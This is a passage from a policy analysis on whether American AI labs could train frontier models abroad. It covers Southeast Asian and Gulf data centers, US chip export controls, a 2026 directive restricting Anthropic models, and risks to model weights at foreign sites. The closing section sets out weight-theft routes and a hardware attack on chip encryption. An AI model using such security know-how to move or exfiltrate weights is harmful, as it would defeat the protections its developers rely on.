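State governments add their own conditions. Selangor, the richest state, wants 30 percent local content in areas such as cooling systems and chip design. In November 2025, Johor stopped approving Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centers, which have simpler infrastructure and often older cooling. A state official said one could use as much as 50 million liters of water a day, according to The Business Times' *South-east Asia seeks data centre investments*. Operators of Johor's 19 working data centers requested a combined 73 million liters a day, but the state approved 21 million,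 according to The Straits Times' *Data centres use just over 1% of Johor’s treated water output*.

Water need not stop a lab that is willing to pay for better cooling. Johor allows data centers to use at most 1.8 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. At that limit, a gigawatt site would use 43 million liters a day, twice the amount approved for all 19 existing sites. Malay Mail's *How Johor vets data centres* (2026) quotes a state official as saying that systems that pipe liquid directly to the chips, or submerge them in it, use between 0.05 and 0.2 liters per kilowatt-hour. At those rates, the gigawatt site would need less than 5 million liters a day. It could also use treated wastewater, as some operators in Johor already do.

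Residents may still object. In February 2026, about 50 people protested outside a 300-megawatt site that the Chinese company ZData was building in southern Johor, the first protest of its kind in Malaysia. They complained about dust and water, and some reported lower water pressure even before the site opened. ZData denied responsibility for the water problems. Data centers use only about 1 percent of Johor's treated water, but that is unlikely to reassure residents who lose water in the drought that the state expects to peak in March 2027.

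### Google's $15 billion plan

On November 4, 2026, Google said it would spend $15 billion in Malaysia in 2027 and 2028. It already runs a campus in Selangor and plans to add campuses there and in the neighboring state of Negeri Sembilan. Its plan shows what a large American company now has to offer. According to The Straits Times' *Google to invest US$15 billion in Malaysia in 2027 and 2028*, Google will pay for all its electricity and its direct connection costs, and add more than a gigawatt of clean energy to the grid.

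Google will also finance a $160 million reservoir and treatment plant in Negeri Sembilan that can deliver 65 million liters of drinking water a day. The state government will own both once they are finished. When reporters asked about the environment, Anwar replied that the government had set the conditions and Google had accepted them, according to Infobae's *Google invertirá USD 15.000 millones en Malasia para centros de datos* (2026). The waterworks make up about 1 percent of Google's $15 billion budget, a small expense for a company that wants to avoid the kind of opposition it faces in the United States.

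At about $4 billion per 100 megawatts, Google's $15 billion would buy only 375 megawatts, and part of the money will go to energy, water and worker training. The capacity could be higher because Google designs its own chips, which may cost it less than Nvidia's, but two or three campuses would still have to share it. The first campus was tied to a new region of Google's cloud service, and Google Cloud's *Advancing Malaysia Together* (2024) presented it as support for the Malaysian government's plan to move public services to the cloud. The new campuses will probably do mostly the same kind of work.

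### Whether a frontier training run would fit

Most of Malaysia's data centers are too small for frontier training. DC Byte puts the typical Johor campus at 200 to 300 megawatts, built in phases as customers sign up. A lab would have to link four or five of them for a gigawatt training run. Sedenak Tech Park in Johor has at least three campuses close together, so linking them is feasible, but the lab would have to displace the existing tenants. Lim reports that most of Johor's committed capacity is for storage and social media.

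Smaller training runs are possible, and Chinese companies appear to do them. An industry figure quoted in The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions* (2025) said that Chinese companies train AI models with Malaysian computing power. American labs could also run experiments in Malaysia or serve users across Southeast Asia from there.

The most promising site for something larger is in Selangor. In August 2026, the operator DayOne signed a memorandum with the state utility's generation company to study up to 1.5 gigawatts of on-site power for a new development, which would be enough for a frontier training run. But the companies have not yet completed feasibility studies or signed a final agreement, and turbines are so scarce that the plant is unlikely to reach full capacity before 2029. DayOne is also an awkward choice of landlord for an American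 lab because, although its headquarters are in Singapore, it was formerly part of GDS, a data center company from Shanghai.

### Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam

Malaysia has more than half of the data center capacity under construction in Southeast Asia, and each of its neighbors has to solve a different problem to catch up.

In Indonesia, the main obstacles are approvals and a lack of experience with large data centers. The operator DCI Indonesia plans a campus of more than a gigawatt on Bintan, the island next to Batam, with about 500 megawatts in the first phase. That is more than 60 times what Batam had in operation in mid-2025. A planned 2-gigawatt floating solar farm at Batam would export its power to Singapore, so it would do little for a lab on Batam.

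Thailand's data center industry near Bangkok is small but growing quickly, and consultants report more inquiries as Malaysia tightens its rules. Its main constraint is probably fuel. Thailand generates more than half of its electricity from gas and imports much of that gas in liquefied form, so it is more exposed than Malaysia to the war in the Gulf.

Vietnam's main obstacle is its grid, especially in the north, where a heat wave and low reservoirs caused blackouts that stopped factories in 2023. Vietnam has since added transmission lines, but a gigawatt data center would compete for power with the manufacturers that have moved there from China, and they employ far more people.

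### Chinese tenants and American chips

Malaysia has sought investment from both American and Chinese companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have invested there, as have Alibaba and Tencent. The American companies usually build their own data centers, while the Chinese ones often rent space from an operator and bring their own servers, which is called colocation. Counting buildings by owner therefore understates the Chinese presence. *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom* (Chai, 2026) estimates that Chinese workloads may equal or exceed American ones once colocation is included. DC Byte told Lim that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is the largest customer of the Chinese operators in Johor.

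US officials worry that Nvidia chips sold to Malaysia will end up in China, or that Chinese companies will use them in Malaysia. Malaysia has more to lose from this than most host countries because its AI data centers need American chips but would lose a large share of their tenants if they turned Chinese customers away.

Malaysia's first major response dealt with smuggling. Since July 2025, anyone who exports or re-exports a high-performance American AI chip from Malaysia, or moves one through the country, has needed a permit. A company that rents out chips in Johor over the internet doesn't need a permit, because the chips stay in the country.

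In November 2026, The New York Times reported that the Malaysian company Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. YTL said it was "completely untrue" that its data centers had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. The US Commerce Department then put Speedmatrix, its Singaporean parent Megaspeed and five other companies on its Entity List. *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist* explains that suppliers need a license to send these companies American technology, and that the department will normally refuse one. A separate US rule tightened licensing for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries.

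Malaysia sided with Washington within days. On November 24, its trade ministry said it would advise all data center operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. Customs officials are also investigating whether Speedmatrix re-exported any chips. Chinese customers may use as much computing in this market as American ones, but the notice is only advice and names just seven companies, which don't include ByteDance.

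The Malaysian government is drafting a broader law that would require operators to disclose their data centers' locations, their largest customers, how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use. That could reassure American officials enough to keep allowing chip exports to Malaysia. The disclosures would also show the Malaysian government fairly accurately how much computing an American lab was renting there.

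## Export controls on chips

Malaysia's government is willing to police its data centers for Washington because the country can't get the best AI chips without American permission. Every other host country considered so far also needs that permission. A US government that had given private labs the lowest priority for electricity could also stop them from equipping a site abroad by refusing to license the chip exports.

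As of early December 2026, US export rules target Chinese companies and let American ones take chips to most of the places a lab might choose. But officials could turn the rules against a departing lab within days by making only a few changes.

### Which chips need permission

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls. It scores each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations the chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. For data center chips, the strictest category starts at 4,800. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, scores nearly 16,000, so any chip that a frontier lab would choose for training is far above the limit. The controls also cover servers containing these chips.

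Many of these chips never pass through the United States. Nvidia designs them in California, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and other firms may assemble the servers in Asia and ship them straight to Abu Dhabi. US law still applies under the foreign direct product rule, which covers a chip made abroad if the chip, or the main equipment in the factory that made it, is a product of American technology or software. Every leading chip factory depends on American machines and design software, so the rule covers all the chips a lab would want, including those Google designs for itself.

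The law also covers chips after their first export. A company in Oslo that sends its chips to Dubai is re-exporting them, and a company in Dubai that sells its chips to a buyer in the same country is making an in-country transfer. Either may need a license. The bureau rewrote many of its chip rules in November 2026 but kept this worldwide reach, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone who willfully ships without a required license risks up to 20 years in prison.

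### Where a lab needs a license now

US regulations sort countries into Country Groups. Group D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 covers those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 covers 22 countries under an arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Groups A:5 and A:6 are for friendlier countries. Advanced chips need a license if they are going to a country in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless that country is also in A:5 or A:6. Israel, for example, is in both D:4 and A:6, so chips going to buyers there don't need a license.

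A buyer based in a D:5 country or Macau, or with its ultimate parent there, needs a license wherever it operates. The bureau confirmed this in May 2026 after a year of confusion, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk of chips being diverted. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.

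| Possible host | Position in US rules | What an American lab needs to bring in its own chips |
|---|---|---|
| Canada and the Nordic countries | A:5 | No license |
| UAE | A:5, with a special license rule | A place on a list of approved companies, or a license |
| Saudi Arabia | D:4 | A license |
| Qatar | D:4 | A license, from an agreed total for US companies |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand | Named in the November rule | No license, but regular reports |
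| Vietnam | Long in D:1 | A license |

Labs can take chips most freely to Canada and the Nordic countries, but they would struggle to get a gigawatt of power there. Governments in the Gulf can supply power faster, though labs need the US government's approval to take chips there.

Licensing can take months and often runs late, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. This need not delay a new site, because the supplier can apply during construction. A refusal after the building is finished is the greater danger.

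### Chinese neighbors in Malaysia

An American lab that owned its chips could still bring them to Johor without a license. The exporter would have to report monthly, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), and the exemption doesn't override other export controls. A lab that rented chips from a Malaysian or Singaporean operator would be in a weaker position because the operator would import them.

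Under one of those other controls, in effect since November 19, exporters need a license for chips going to any data center that gives companies based in D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP of computing. That equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those chips would draw roughly one megawatt, while a Johor campus may have 200 or 300 megawatts. The limit applies to a whole data center, or to several linked ones, so a lab that shared a building with a large Chinese customer might need a license for its own chips.

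Part of the rule may not apply to ByteDance, the largest customer of Johor's Chinese operators. The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media or in online shops. ByteDance could run TikTok's recommendations in Johor under that exemption, but not train a large language model.

Operators that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". If many of them drop their Chinese customers instead, American labs could gain space and power in Johor, provided they act before other customers do. The freed capacity would probably be in blocks too small for a frontier training run.

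### How the Gulf got its chips

The Gulf shows how much US chip policy can change within a few years. In October 2023, the Biden administration extended its China controls to much of the Middle East, fearing that chips sold there would reach China. Washington allowed no major shipments to the Gulf states for two years, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026).

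The Trump administration approved American companies first. Microsoft and Oracle received licenses for projects in the UAE, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described "very strict conditions", according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. Then, on November 19, 2025, the administration approved G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

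The 35,000 chips Humain could then buy are a small number for frontier training. Humain's October 2026 deal with Nvidia works out to about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 35,000 chips need about 110 megawatts, or about a ninth of the power of a one-gigawatt site, which would need more than 300,000 chips to fill. Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025) reports that Humain was also planning a 500-megawatt data center for Elon Musk's xAI, which would have needed more than four times as many chips as Humain could buy. xAI or its suppliers would have had to seek further licenses.

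On July 10, 2026, the bureau moved the UAE from D:4 to A:5, the group that contains Canada and most of Europe. Most A:5 members don't need chip licenses, but the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* keeps the requirement for the UAE and waives it only for approved buyers. UAE government agencies are approved, but state-owned corporations and government contractors are not. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are approved until April 6, 2027. If they haven't become American companies by then, they must apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the bureau didn't say what becoming an American company means.

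The July rule also lists eight US companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and covers their subsidiaries. Their approvals have no end date. Anthropic wasn't on the list, although Abu Dhabi's MGX had co-led one of its funding rounds five months earlier. Anthropic could ask to join, and the Commerce Department is supposed to decide within 30 days. It might also rent from Amazon or Google, but the waiver applies only if every end user is on the list, and a lab that rented a whole site might count as an end user.

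The UAE list is close to what a government would need to control where labs build. It lets Washington approve OpenAI and leave out a rival in the same country, without changing its policy toward that country. In July, the bureau used the list to open a market. Under energy favoritism, the bureau could remove a lab from the list, and the lab would then need a license for each new shipment.

On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028 (Commerce Department, 2026). Of these, 100,000 are for QAI, the country's state-owned AI company, and 200,000 are for data centers that US companies operate there. At 3.1 kilowatts each, the 200,000 chips would need about 620 megawatts. That is too few chips to fill a one-gigawatt site, and all the US companies in Qatar would have to share them. The total could rise later, but a lab that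 wanted to train frontier models in Qatar before 2029 would need a larger allowance or much more powerful chips.

### What the hosts gave for access

Gulf governments offered Washington money, distance from China and, in the UAE's case, military help. The UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Saudi Arabia's crown prince raised an investment pledge from $600 billion to $1 trillion during his visit to Washington in November 2025. Qatar's chip deal followed an economic partnership that the White House valued at $1.2 trillion or more. Together, these sums are nearly twice what the three economies produce in a year, so the real investment will probably be much smaller.

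The promises about China are easier to check. G42 has kept its promise to sell its Huawei holdings, which cleared the way for a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. Humain publicly vowed not to buy Huawei equipment. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become a US company, mostly owned by American investors.

The UAE received better treatment in July after it joined the war against Iran. It carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. An American official told the Wall Street Journal that this showed the White House the UAE was a reliable ally.

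Critics suspect another reason for the approval. Four days before President Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale. The White House denies any conflict of interest, and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that he hadn't discussed the chips with the family or the company's executives. Whatever the reason, a host whose access depends partly on good relations with one president may lose it under the next.

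All of these concessions came from host governments, with little involvement from the labs. Under energy favoritism, a Gulf ruler would have to decide whether an American lab out of favor in Washington was worth a similar effort. The ruler might think so, since a frontier lab would be a valuable tenant. A president who needed Emirati help in a war might allow the lab's chips to be exported, regardless of domestic policy.

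### The AI Diffusion Rule as a model for keeping labs at home

The closest the United States has come to a rule against leaving was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. It required a license for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, with exceptions for trusted countries and companies. A large American company could get a general authorization to build data centers in most countries, but it had to accept ceilings on how much of its AI computing power it placed abroad:

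- At least 50 percent had to stay in the United States.
- No more than 25 percent could be outside the United States and 18 close allies.
- No more than 7 percent could be in any one country outside that group.

The 18 allies included Canada, Norway, Sweden, Finland and Denmark, but not Iceland, the Gulf states or any country in Southeast Asia. To put one gigawatt in the UAE, a company would have needed at least 14.3 gigawatts in total (1 ÷ 0.07), with half of it in the United States.

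Ceilings like these would tighten automatically under energy favoritism because they depend on how much computing power a company has at home. If the government froze a lab at 2 gigawatts in the United States, the lab could add at most 2 gigawatts abroad. No more than 1 gigawatt of that could be outside the allied countries, and no more than 280 megawatts could be in any single non-allied country. A new lab with no computing power at home could not build any abroad.

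The Diffusion Rule had a large gap because a company accepted its ceilings only in return for the general authorization, which it needed for places like the UAE or Malaysia. American companies could bring chips to the 18 allies without that authorization, so a lab that wanted to build only in Canada or Norway could have moved as many chips there as it liked. A government that wanted to keep labs at home would have to apply the ceilings to allies as well.

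It would also have to overcome the opposition that defeated the first version. Chip companies and partner countries protested, and on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned a replacement, and the November rule formally repealed most of the old one. A version that restricted Canada and Norway would probably anger more allies, and its supporters would struggle to argue that it kept chips away from China.

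The legal steps would be easy by comparison. The Secretary of Commerce can already add countries to the five in the November rule, in consultation with the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Officials would then have to remove the exemption for American companies and start refusing licenses. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, they don't need to give notice or take comments first. They released the November rule on a Monday, and it took effect that Thursday, with 30 days' grace for some shipments already on the way.

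The 2018 act also exempts these decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies. A lab could still bring a constitutional claim, but it would be far less likely to win than the companies that overturned Québec's electricity decrees.

### Bills, domestic priority and a threatened tax

Congress has considered several bills that would make such a policy easier to enforce. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require advanced chips to be able to confirm their location. One method is for a trusted server to send a chip a signal and time the reply. At the speed of light in optical fiber, a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometers of the server. The bill's sponsors want to catch smugglers, but the same checks would show officials how much of a lab's computing power was abroad.

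The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to people who use American chips over the internet. The House passed it in January 2026, but it hadn't become law by November 22, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). The bill covers foreign users, so it wouldn't stop an American lab from using its own chips in another country.

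Rules that give domestic buyers priority are a more serious threat to a lab that moves abroad. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their products to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. In 2025, the Senate included the act in its defense bill, but Congress dropped it from the final version.

Officials then adopted a similar policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of license applications to export chips to China, for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. An exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any order for use in the United States or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. The exporter's total shipments of the product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers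 for use in the United States.

Applying those conditions to every country would especially hurt labs that move abroad. A lab's chips would count as domestic use in Ohio but not in Norway. In a shortage, manufacturers would have to supply buyers with American sites first, and under energy favoritism, the public project would have the most room for new chips of any buyer.

President Trump has proposed the cruder method of taxing American companies that build data centers abroad. On November 20, 2026, he threatened them with a "tremendous tax" and named a project in Finland that he wouldn't allow. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he gave no details and admitted he hadn't yet told his own officials. His legal power to impose the tax is doubtful because the Constitution gives that power to Congress, where Democrats will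 control both chambers from January.

A modest tax would deter a lab that wanted to build abroad only to save time. On a 100-megawatt site costing $4 billion, a 14 percent tax would cancel the $543 million gain estimated with the Carnegie model for finishing a year sooner. But if the lab had no power at home, the site would be worth $10 billion after costs, so the lab could pay a 100 percent tax and still come out $6 billion ahead. A tax would therefore mostly keep home the labs that could have waited, while those with no power at home would pay it and leave. Stopping them would require refusing to license the chips.

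### Why a chip ban might not hold

US chip export policy changes within a data center's working life. In January 2026, officials relaxed their policy on China, and by the end of May they had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to House committee data cited in HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. In November, they restricted what Chinese companies could rent abroad.

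Officials also disagree among themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of resisting tougher rules, according to Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026). When the November rule appeared, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) stated, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

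These reversals help a lab that can order chips while the rules are loose, but they make a foreign site riskier afterward. A site that runs for 12 years and replaces its chips every four needs two more sets after the first. If each replacement order has a 10 percent chance of being refused, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one is refused. The lab could keep using its old chips, but they would soon be too slow to compete with new ones.

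Chips that have already left the country are much harder to control. In its May 2026 guidance, the bureau told legitimate data center operators that they didn't have to stop using chips they already had, at least until further notice. It threatens to restrict future supplies to operators that serve Chinese customers without a license. If a government introduced energy favoritism after a lab had equipped its foreign site, the lab could therefore still have several years of useful computing. To prevent this, the government would have to restrict chip exports before it cut off power at home.

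The November rule shows how officials might regulate chips that are already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that installed chips can need a new authorization if the data center starts using them to serve restricted customers. Officials could write a similar rule requiring a lab to get permission before using its Norwegian chips for a large frontier training run.

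US regulators might also claim that the activity had always been illegal. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now says a 2023 rule already banned renting computing power to Chinese companies, although the rule never expressly mentioned it. Such a claim would be hard to enforce against a foreign operator but easier to enforce against an American lab, which has executives, offices and bank accounts in the United States.

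Smuggling is a serious weakness in the export controls on China. According to an American indictment, smugglers used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real Nvidia servers to dummies, then sent the real servers to China. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the California server maker Super Micro. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the Commerce Department didn't blacklist Megaspeed until 17 months later.

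Smuggling wouldn't help a frontier lab much. A one-gigawatt site needs more than 4,000 of Nvidia's large racks, each with 72 chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said one such system weighs nearly 1.8 metric tons, so the whole shipment would weigh around 8,000 tons. A well-known American company couldn't hide that from its auditors, investors and suppliers, and its executives would risk prison. Smuggling is more likely to harm a lab by giving Washington a reason to cut off chip exports to its host country. The bureau has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face new license requirements or be moved to a less favorable Country Group.

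Few other governments could use chips to keep their labs at home. The United States can do so because American companies design most of the best AI chips and make many of the machines that produce them. Taiwan could withhold TSMC's chips, and the Netherlands could withhold the ASML machines that TSMC buys, but each would put its most important company at risk. China can restrict exports of its own chips, but its labs go to Malaysia mainly to use American ones.

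If France gave a public AI project priority access to its nuclear power, the French company Mistral could move its training to Sweden and buy the same Nvidia chips there. To prevent the move, the French government would have to persuade the US government to block the chip exports or the Swedish government to deny Mistral electricity.

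## Model weights, training data and legal control of foreign sites

A lab with chips in Sweden or Abu Dhabi still needs training code, data and staff there, and usually the weights of an earlier model to build on. After training, it has to send the new weights home or to wherever it serves its customers.

Model weights and training data take up little room, so the obstacles to moving them abroad are mostly legal. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives the size of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a wallet-sized drive. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), or perhaps 60 terabytes of text, which a 100-gigabit-per-second line can carry in 80 minutes.

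| What the lab sends | Main legal limits for an American lab |
|---|---|
| Model weights | No standing license rule for friendly countries, apparently, but officials can impose one by letter |
| Training code | Generally free to go to friendly countries, unless a letter covers it |
| Training data | Privacy, copyright and data residency laws, and US limits on bulk personal data |
| Staff | The host's visa rules, and US limits on sharing controlled technology with foreigners |

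Besides restricting chips, the AI Diffusion Rule put model weights on the US control list for the first time. It covered the weights of closed models, which developers keep private, if training took more than 10^26 operations. According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, only companies headquartered in the most trusted countries could store such weights abroad, in data centers that met strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security, personnel and supply chains.

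Congress's auditor, GAO, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect in May 2026, although the Trump administration wasn't enforcing it. In June 2026, the Commerce Department therefore still had a control on weights, but it had promised not to use it and found another way to control a model.

### The June 2026 directive

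On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, for government agencies and selected partners, and Claude Fable 5, a version for general use with safeguards against hacking. Three days later, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world.

According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the letter barred Anthropic from taking the models out of the United States, moving them between foreign countries or passing them to someone else within a foreign country. It also barred Anthropic from releasing them to a foreigner inside the United States, which US law calls a deemed export. That ban applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that some of them had created and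 maintained the models.

Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. More than 80 security experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

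The partner was reportedly Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and one of its computing suppliers. A lab that moves abroad to escape its government may still rent its data centers from a company that talks to that government.

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. In a June 26 letter, he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of trusted organizations, including their foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this letter did not relax the restrictions on Fable 5. A letter dated June 30 then lifted the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1.

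According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

### What a similar letter would do to a foreign training site

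The Commerce Department relied on two legal powers. The first comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets officials tell a company that it needs a license when its product might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers to require a license for every foreigner in every country.

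Lawyers disagree most about whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that remote use of software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt sees only the answer and never the weights or source code, so the developer hasn't released the technology. The government might reply that a rival can train its own model on millions of answers, a practice called distillation. But the rules on deemed exports don't treat handing over a finished program as releasing its source code, even though people can work out the code with great effort.

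No court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped its case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

These doubts would help a lab that serves foreign customers from Ohio much more than one that trains in Abu Dhabi, where the weights are abroad from the start. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself, and Harvard Law Review agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release.

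If a lab wanted to continue training an existing model in Abu Dhabi, it would have to export the weights, and a letter that arrived before they were sent would block the export. The lab could keep an encrypted backup abroad, because US rules generally don't count storing properly encrypted data in friendly countries as an export. But it couldn't train the model while the weights stayed encrypted, because the chips have to work on decrypted weights.

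If the lab trains a new model from scratch at a foreign site, the weights were never in the United States and so were never exported from it. This is probably the lab's best legal argument against US control. Officials would have to argue that US law covers the weights because the lab made them with American chips and code. The Diffusion Rule extended US control to some weights produced abroad, but it is no longer in effect.

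If the argument failed, the lab would need a license to send the model from Abu Dhabi to Norway, or to give Emirati engineers access to it. It wouldn't need one to send the model to its own servers in the United States, because that isn't an export. A letter like the one in June would therefore push the lab to move the model back to the United States, even though the lab had gone abroad to build.

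A lab would probably comply with an order before contesting it, as Anthropic did, because violations can be crimes. The June order lasted 18 days. A gigawatt site left idle for that long would lose up to about $1.2 billion in rent at the Carnegie model's prices, although American staff might be able to keep a training run going.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the November rule now also lets officials notify individual companies that they need a license to send specified items to particular people or places. As of August, officials had published no clear standard for limiting access to a model. In a letter on the U.S. Senate website (2026), senators asked the administration to explain within 30 days what standards it used.

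### Stealing weights from a foreign site

The break-even calculations for building abroad left out the risk of theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, is still the usual standard for assessing security. It describes 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels based on which attackers a lab can stop.

| Level | Attackers the lab can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
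| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the same agencies |

A lab needs the top two security levels at home mainly to guard against foreign spies, but abroad it may need them against its host government, whose intelligence service has legal power over the landlord, local staff, telecom company and border. RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could reach SL5 without help from its own government's national security agencies. Under energy favoritism, those agencies would probably be busy protecting the public project.

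Labs have improved their security since then, but it was weak to begin with. The security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 for its most capable models was not designed to stop states that specifically targeted the company.

A lab can slow theft over the network by limiting outgoing traffic. At one megabyte a second, copying 2.8 terabytes takes 32 days, which gives the lab time to notice. A site that only trains models has no customers to answer, so it can keep such a limit more easily than an inference site can. The training site would still need a faster, closely guarded route for its own backups.

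The limit does not stop someone inside the building from carrying data out on a portable drive. Training sites need constant repairs. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, most of them due to hardware. At that rate, a site with 300,000 chips would have around 140 interruptions a day. Technicians would spend every shift opening racks and removing failed parts, and a lab in a small host country would have to hire many of them locally or fly them in.

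Encryption inside the chips gives only partial protection. Modern processors can keep data encrypted in memory and let a distant owner verify that nobody has tampered with the processor. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the security firm Synkhronix broke these protections on Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They also showed that the attack could undermine Nvidia's protections. The attacker has to attach a device to the machine, which is hard at a US site but much easier for a host government that can order the landlord to give it access.

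The UAE is a host country with hacking expertise. In 2021, three former American intelligence and military employees agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million to settle US charges that they had provided hacking services for an Emirati company. The case is stronger evidence of the country's abilities than of its intentions toward a lab, and the UAE has good reasons not to anger Washington.

The UAE has also committed to protecting sensitive American technology, and US officials cited those commitments when they relaxed its export status in July, according to Morgan Lewis. Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42 came with binding security assurances to the US and UAE governments. But the two governments don't appear to have published the full terms, and there seems to be no public audit of an Emirati site against RAND's levels. The safeguards are mainly meant to keep American technology from China, and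 they offer less protection against the Emirati government, which would have to help enforce them.

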